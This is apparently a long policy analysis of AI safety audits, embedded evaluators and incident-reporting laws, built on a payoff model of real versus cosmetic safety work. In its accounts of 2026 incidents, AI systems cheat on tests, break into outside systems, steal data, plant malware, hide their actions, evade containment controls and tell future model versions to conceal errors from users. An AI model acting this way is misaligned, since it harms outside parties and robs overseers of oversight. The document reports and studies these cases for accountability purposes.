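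Holmström also proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it is free to obtain and use. Holmström's principal can adjust the contract to respond weakly to weak evidence. In the payoff model here, every adverse finding causes the same exposure loss, L, and a company can escape it by staying silent. This is why the careless checkers' findings could not make real work the best choice, however large L was.

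Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk, because the agent can bear the full consequences of its actions. A large company may be nearly indifferent to risk, but it could not cover the losses from a disaster that exceeded its assets. In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) studied agents who are indifferent to risk but whose losses are capped. They note that the benefits of a more precise signal are generally hard to quantify, and so hard to compare with its cost.

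### More false alarms for sincere companies

A company that sincerely invests in safety may not get real safety work. In the running example, checkers expose cosmetic work with probability 0.3 and wrongly condemn real work with probability 0.1. Suppose that sincere work succeeds half the time, and that checkers look only at outcomes, so they condemn failed sincere work as often as cosmetic work. The sincere company then faces an adverse finding with probability 0.2. With L at $1 billion, it earns 300 − 120 − 200, or −$20 million. Cosmetic work earns the same, so the payoff gap falls from $100 million to zero.

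With these numbers, sincere work is more profitable than cosmetic work only if its chance of success is above 50%, and more profitable than silence only if that chance is above 60%. Outcome checks therefore give a developer one more reason to stick to problems it already knows how to solve.

Evidence about effort can restore the gap between sincere and cosmetic work. Holmström suggests collecting further evidence only after a bad outcome, which saves money. Suppose every apparent failure leads to an inquiry into what the team knew and did, and the inquiry clears sincere companies 60% of the time and cosmetic ones 10% of the time. The probability of an adverse finding falls to 0.08 for the sincere company and 0.27 for the cosmetic one. Sincere work then earns $100 million and cosmetic work $10 million, even though half of the sincere work still fails.

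### The advantage of not looking

The same uncertainty gives a company a reason to avoid studying its own safeguards. Before any such inquiries exist, the sincere company's expected loss from adverse findings is $200 million if it doesn't investigate its safeguard. Suppose a thorough internal investigation costs $10 million and always shows whether the safeguard works. If the safeguard works, the expected loss is $100 million. If it doesn't, a repair costs $250 million, perhaps because it delays a release, and the expected loss afterwards is again $100 million, for a total of $350 million. The company could instead ignore the bad result, but the investigation would have left an incriminating document. If that raises the probability of exposure to 0.5, the expected loss is $500 million, so the repair is cheaper.

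On average, looking costs the company 10 + ½ × 100 + ½ × 350, or $235 million, $35 million more than not looking. Looking would be the cheaper choice if the repair cost less than $180 million. So a company has the strongest reason to stay ignorant of the faults that are most expensive to fix. Ignorance also makes a company's silence more believable to investors, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

A harsher penalty for known faults would make ignorance even more attractive. In a footnote, Holmström considers insurance where only the customer can reveal an accident. The contract cannot make reporting the accident worse for the customer than bearing the damage, because the customer would then hide it. A developer that decides whether to run a test can similarly avoid the penalty by not running it.

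A duty to investigate removes that option by penalizing the company for not investigating. In the example, breaking the duty would have to cost the company more than $35 million on average. If auditors noticed a missing investigation 80% of the time, a fine of $44 million would be enough. Auditors can usually tell whether a company ran a test, even when nobody can measure the risk itself.

The company could still comply by running a weak test. A test that cost the same $10 million but caught only a tenth of broken safeguards would leave it $12.5 million worse off than not testing. The thorough test would leave it $35 million worse off, so it would choose the weak one. The duty therefore has to specify how sensitive the test must be. One way to measure sensitivity is to plant known faults and count how many the test finds. OpenAI does something similar when it tests its misconduct monitor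 on synthetic cases.

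## What can auditors with inside access establish, and on whose terms?

A company that tests its own safeguards also decides which results to publish. Outside auditors with inside access can remove some of that discretion. Their access should raise the exposure probability, qC. It could also lower the false-alarm probability, qR, because an auditor who can read the records is less likely to mistake an honest failure for neglect. Both effects depend on what the auditor may see and who controls which findings become public.

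### What each kind of access can disprove

Auditors can usually disprove a safety claim more easily than they can confirm one, because a single counterexample is enough. Deeper access gives them more places to look for one.

The shallowest access is an ordinary account on the public interface. With it, an auditor can disprove a claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request by finding one phrasing that gets the model to comply. But a model that refuses to write code for a cyberattack looks much like one that can't, so to disprove a claim that the model lacks the skill, an auditor needs a version with the safeguards switched off.

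The next step is access to the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. If the model wrote that it was probably being tested, this can disprove a claim that a good test score reflects ordinary behaviour. Training checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, can disprove a claim that training never encouraged a bad habit. OpenAI has published one such case, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor who saw only the finished model would have struggled to find out when this started.

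Logs record what models did in use. They can disprove a claim that a monitor covered every internal task, or that no model ever tried to get around its controls, but only if they are complete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research investigated. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, Reuters reported. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

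Governance records, such as release checklists, minutes and records of decisions, can disprove a claim that a safety committee approved a model before release, for instance if the approval is dated after the release. Interviews with staff can disprove a claim that the company follows its written policy, because engineers know which steps people skip. Interviews can also point an auditor to problems that no document mentions. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

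Deep access to one part of a company can still mislead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about the thing examined and wrong about the company:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system, while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe what customers use.
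- Parts that are safe alone become unsafe when the company combines them.
- The public product is well protected, but the files that contain the model are easier to steal.

A company could exploit any of these by doing real safety work on the system auditors will see and cosmetic work elsewhere, much as Royal Caribbean fitted its advanced wastewater equipment to the three ships that sailed in Alaska.

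### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can rely on an audit. They estimate the costs only loosely.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, raw reasoning, some documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
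| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence, broken policies, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, secret systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
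| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor can pursue any concern and must be paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 is meant to work even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

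In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. With prompt investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most for cosmetic safety work, because the typical misleading claim is true but selective, and AAL-2 is the first level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch cherry-picked results. The audit costs little compared with the $100 million that cosmetic work saves in the running example. With an exposure loss, L, of $1 billion, a $1 million audit that raised qC by only one percentage point would widen the payoff gap by $10 million.

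However, nobody has measured how often audits at each level catch what the table lists. Several of the paper's contributors also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and could gain from demand for it.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest attempt so far to assess whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the company which non-public facts METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report on the industry.

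METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly could have started small ones at the time but couldn't have made them very hard to detect or stop.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also discloses the limits of the exercise. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and the public wouldn't be told. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR noted this explicitly only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR says it made these choices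 because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. That probably made it easier for them to take part, but it limits the effect on the payoff gap. If people learn only that the industry has a problem, they will blame a developer that does cosmetic work no more than one that does real work. The private reports may still have led some of the companies to fix problems, which would reduce risk without changing the public's opinion of any of them.

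### How silent exit removes the worst findings

A right to leave unannounced (silent exit) matters most when the findings are very bad. Suppose half of adverse findings are mild and cost the company $100 million, and the other half are severe and cost $1.9 billion. The average exposure loss is still $1 billion. With the careful checkers of the running example (qC = 0.3, qR = 0.1), real safety work earns $100 million more than cosmetic work.

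If the company can leave before publication, at a cost of $200 million in lost credit and damaged relations with the assessor, it will accept a mild finding but leave to avoid a severe one. The expected loss from cosmetic work falls from $300 million to 0.15 × $100 million + 0.15 × $200 million, or $45 million. The expected loss from real work falls from $100 million to $15 million. Cosmetic work now earns $235 million and real work earns $165 million, so real work goes from earning $100 million more than cosmetic work to earning $70 million less. The assessor is as skilled as before and everything it publishes is accurate, but the public sees only the mild findings.

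Leaving would have to cost a company more than $900 million to make real work the better choice again. If nobody hears that the company left, leaving is unlikely to cost it nearly that much. METR's report includes four companies, and under its terms the public would not have learned of a fifth that had joined and left.

An assessor could end silent exit by naming the participants at the start. In the example, companies doing cosmetic work leave 15% of the time and those doing real work leave 5% of the time, so anyone who saw a company leave should triple the odds that its work was cosmetic. Companies could still decline to join. But if the public stopped giving credit for safety to companies that stayed out, only those doing real work would have a reason to join, because only real work is profitable under the careful checkers.

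### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much deeper access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators who would work inside the company. Reuters quotes him as saying they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Days after Amodei's statement, OpenAI also agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

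Within a week, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

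Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but a harsh report could endanger much more than its evaluation fee. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

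The right to publish was soon in dispute. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both developers were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and preventing people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the details a rival would want can be the same ones a reader needs to judge the risk.

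Both companies rejected parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would work under these weaker terms if it counts as a new firm. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

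Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and left out.

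ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a METR review, published later that autumn and separate from the embedded programme, that drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the full details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up too. So an invited assessor can publish unwelcome conclusions, but the public may have to take them partly on trust.

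### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors would receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible.

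Of the engagements whose length is public, Apollo Research's is the longest. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. It will also study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

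METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and can set its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring will not start until its scope is agreed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and the newsletter thezvi says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

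Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, with access that Transluce calls "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff who take part. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

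Critics agree. Von Arx said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who haven't been approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. It notes that OpenAI itself describes METR's scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise.

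OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a broader assessment in early 2027. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees and ask OpenAI to confirm in a formal statement what they have learned in conversation. But Altman promised employee-like access, and these agreements fall well short of it.

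They do improve on silent exit in one respect, because readers would learn of a refusal even if they never learned what the auditor was kept from seeing. Transluce will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain the limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

They learn little from a refusal, though, if honest companies also have good reasons to refuse. Suppose a company doing cosmetic work declines an important request 60% of the time, and a company doing real work declines one 40% of the time to protect trade secrets. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, just below the 1.56 required in the running example. If refusals were the only evidence, no exposure loss could make real safety work the most profitable choice. Now suppose an industry standard defined which secrets companies may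 keep, and the rates fell to 40% for cosmetic work and 10% for real work. The ratio would be 4, and refusals would become useful evidence. A common standard for access would help the public even if it let companies keep some secrets.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Companies choose the assessors in all of these arrangements, and sometimes pay them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The researchers worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

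The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose some plants for a new system and left the rest under the usual one. In the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams later repeated the measurements at some plants to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

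Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. The auditors had therefore caught at most about one violator in eight. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. As a rough illustration, if that reduction applied evenly to the plants that had wrongly passed, auditors would catch about 82% of violators instead of 12%, with no new way of measuring pollution. In the payoff model, qC would rise from 0.12 to 0.82.

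Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, relative to the other plants. So in Gujarat, more honest checking led to more real work, an effect that Lyon and Maxwell's model could not address. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements alone.

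A simple example shows why the changes support each other. Suppose an AI auditor charges $1 million a year and would lose five years of fees, or $5 million, by failing a client that can hire someone else. A reviewer repeats one audit in five and always recognises a false pass, in which case the auditor loses its accreditation, worth $10 million. The expected penalty for a false pass is $2 million, less than the $5 million in lost fees, so the auditor does better to pass the client. Random assignment removes the $5 million loss. The auditor could still save $500,000 by doing a superficial job, but the expected $2 million penalty is enough to deter that.

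The calculation changes if the reviewer can't recognise most false passes. The Gujarat teams could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Nobody has an instrument that measures the risk from an AI system, and two competent and careful teams might reach different conclusions. If the reviewer recognised only one false pass in five, the expected penalty would fall to $400,000, less than the saving from superficial work, so an auditor who no longer depended on the client could still do a poor job.

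Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI and few organisations can assess them. Those organisations specialise, so a random draw might send weapons experts to examine a model's inner workings. A regulator could group assessors by skill and draw from within each group, but with only two or three assessors in a group, companies would soon know them all.

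Repeat checks should work better for audits of records. A second team could read the same logs, rerun the same tests and check whether a safety committee had signed a decision before the release. Careful people should agree on these facts, so a false pass would be easier to recognise.

In AI, the choice of auditor may matter even more than the fee. Tom's Guide reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and that Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. An unpaid assessor can still lose access. "Evaluators have this very privileged access," Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters, but "they know that it comes at a cost". Pooled funding would do little about this as long as each company could decide whom to invite back. Companies would also have to admit whichever qualified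 assessor an outside body sent, on terms the companies did not write.

### Audit duties, and what they should cover

No such body exists under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026. The one-page accord makes independent evaluation one of four safety measures, but Reuters reports that it doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. It is also voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". OpenAI wrote that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. With so little detail, very different kinds of assessment could meet the same promise, much as very different bug bounties met the 2023 commitments.

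Legislators have proposed firmer arrangements. Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act both contain audit duties. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. This defence would make certificates valuable, but if developers could choose among certifiers, it would also attract them to the most lenient one. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed that auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct.

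A law requiring audits would prevent companies from declining them. It would do less to prevent a company from hiring a friendly auditor or redacting the results, unless it also specified who chooses the auditor, what the company may withhold, and whether the public is told when an audit ends early.

The law would also have to specify whether the auditor should examine procedure or risk. METR (2025) did the first when it reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR examined OpenAI's method rather than measuring the danger itself, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting 9 and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. In one case, an earlier version of a test about biology procedures had overestimated performance, so OpenAI ran all the models again on a corrected version.

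The *Frontier Risk Report* assessed risk directly, but this required more judgment, and METR could conclude only that small rogue deployments were plausible. Such findings will probably produce more false alarms if people treat each one as evidence of bad safety work. Suppose an audit of procedure has a qC of 0.25 and a qR of 0.02, while an audit of risk has a qC of 0.4 and a qR of 0.3. If L is $1 billion, the audit of procedure makes real safety work $130 million more profitable than cosmetic work. The audit of risk exposes more cosmetic work but leaves the two equally profitable.

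If the company rewrote its policy so vaguely that the procedural audit had a qC of only 0.05, cosmetic work would again be more profitable, by $70 million. The auditor therefore needs to check the company against a standard it did not write, as well as against its own promises. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking companies against their stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

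Anthropic wrote in September that embedded evaluators could verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments. That check depends more on release records and unrestricted conversations with staff than on new science, so assessors could do it now if OpenAI agreed.

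## Does compulsory incident reporting expose weak safety work?

Where incident reporting is compulsory, a developer must tell an authority what went wrong after a failure the law covers. This duty doesn't depend on the company or a law giving an assessor access, and the developer can't escape it by leaving an assessment early or making no safety claims. Weak safeguards should fail more often than strong ones, so compulsory reports should expose cosmetic safety work more often than real work. Whether they do depends on which failures must be reported, who reads the reports and whether the company notices its own failures.

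### What the laws require

METR compared four sets of rules in July 2026. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

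| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Yearly summary without company names, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Yearly summary without company names, from 2028 |
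| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Yearly summary without company names, from 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No routine publication |

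The three states also give a developer 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines are longer, at two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

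The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
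- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

Only the deception clause covers an event that injures nobody and does little damage. The European definition doesn't require a catastrophe, but it too depends mostly on harm. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption to critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

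All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. A confidential report is not an adverse finding in the payoff model, because customers and investors never learn which company filed it. An anonymous yearly summary may lower trust in every developer, but it does not change the payoff gap. Officials can still act on a report or pass it to other agencies, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports in California will have.

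### Companies report only what they detect

Publishing incident reports would not be enough to expose weak safety work. Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and files 8 reports. A careless company has 40 incidents, detects 10% and files 4. Anyone who judges safety by the number of reports will think the careless company is twice as safe, even though it has four times as many incidents.

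Suppose each report costs a company $20 million in lost trust. With the running example's other costs unchanged, the careful company does real safety work and earns 300 − 120 − 160, or $20 million. The careless one does cosmetic work and earns 300 − 20 − 80, or $200 million. The reporting rule makes cosmetic work more attractive, because the payoff gap goes from −$100 million when nobody checks to −$180 million.

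If both companies detected every incident, the gap would be +$500 million, so the problem comes from the difference between their detection rates. The careless company would file as many reports as the careful one if it detected 20% of its incidents. It would have to detect 32.5%, and so file 13 reports, for real work to be as profitable as cosmetic work.

A public count of incidents also gives the careful company a reason to monitor less. If it let its detection rate fall from 80% to 10%, it would file one report instead of eight and save $140 million, in addition to any savings on monitoring.

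Hospitals underreport harm too. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' internal incident reports with the harm reviewers found in patients' medical records. The reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harmful events, and staff had not regarded most of the missing ones as reportable. So a low number of reports may be a poor measure of how many patients were harmed.

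A high number of reports can even be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital nursing units and found more detected errors in units where nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly. She thought nurses in those units felt freer to talk about mistakes, so more mistakes came to light. Eight units are a small sample, and the finding doesn't mean that more reports always indicate better care, but it shows that the reversal in the example can happen.

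### Who found the incidents of 2026?

Several AI incidents in 2026 give some idea of how leading developers detect them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity and that OpenAI says it noticed as well. But Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20.

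OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies, in incidents dating back to April, after a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another. Anthropic had not noticed at the time, which counts against its monitoring. But judging companies only by their number of incidents would also penalize Anthropic for searching for old failures and publishing them.

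OpenAI learned in August that its AI had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The company told the government on September 10, at least ten weeks after the event and at least ten days after learning of it. Google confirmed a case from May only after the press had reported it.

Outside researchers revealed another case on September 4, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for programmers and left about 18,000 messages there, including answers to test questions and tips for evading the controls meant to contain them. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

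None of these incidents first became public through a compulsory report. Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches if the companies had kept quiet. That seems right for Anthropic's, but Hugging Face had already announced its breach, and an investigator might have traced it to OpenAI. Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed outside verifiers, so he has a stake in the argument. These cases also can't show how often developers miss incidents, because they include only incidents that someone detected.

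### Did anyone have a duty to report?

Californian law probably would not require a report in most of these cases. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The deception clause might cover the Hugging Face attack, since The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes an agent that tried to hide its actions. The attack took place during a hacking test, but the test was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgment first, and outsiders have little chance to challenge it because the reports are confidential.

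Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing laws wouldn't cover the events on the wiki. He wants legislators to expand them because voluntary disclosure has limits.

European law is harder to apply. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" and the incident had happened months earlier. TNW points out that nobody had shown measurable harm, so it isn't clear that any of the Code's deadlines applied. The AI Act's duty to report also begins only once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased internal research model, although a publicly available model also took part.

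How a company classifies an event can also determine how quickly it discloses it. According to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Security teams have an established routine for telling victims and the public. OpenAI had no such routine for misalignment until September 16, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six new reports.

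### OpenAI's voluntary reports

OpenAI's framework covers many events that the laws leave out, including some that harmed nobody. Any employee can flag an event, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI's most serious known incident, the Hugging Face attack, would have been one of them, the company says, so the new deadlines would not have sped up its disclosure.

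For simpler cases they would be a large improvement. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates OpenAI discovered the incidents. OpenAI published the newest 38 days after discovering it, another after 69 days, and at least three after 114 days. In one of the oldest, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be an incident that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and nearly four more to publish it.

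ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI also warned readers not to treat the six cases as a measure of how often its models misbehave. That warning is sound and also applies to comparisons between companies. A rival that published nothing that week may have had fewer incidents, worse monitoring or stricter legal review.

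### Penalising silence instead of incidents

A regulator could penalise companies for failing to report an incident but not for the incident itself. The careful company would then no longer lose money on its eight reports. The penalty would have to be large, though, if the reports were public. Suppose reporting a detected incident would cost a company $20 million in lost trust, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will reveal the incident if the company hides it. If it is revealed, the company loses the same $20 million and also pays a fine. Hiding is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $80 million, far above the maximum of $1 million per violation that *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes from SB 53.

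Confidentiality makes reporting less costly. If a private report costs only $3 million in staff time and responses to officials, the company will file it even without a fine, because hiding the incident has an expected cost of $4 million. The states' secrecy rules may produce more reports, but the public can't use those reports to tell real safety work from cosmetic work. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing has a similar aim. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this assurance with European practice on data breaches.

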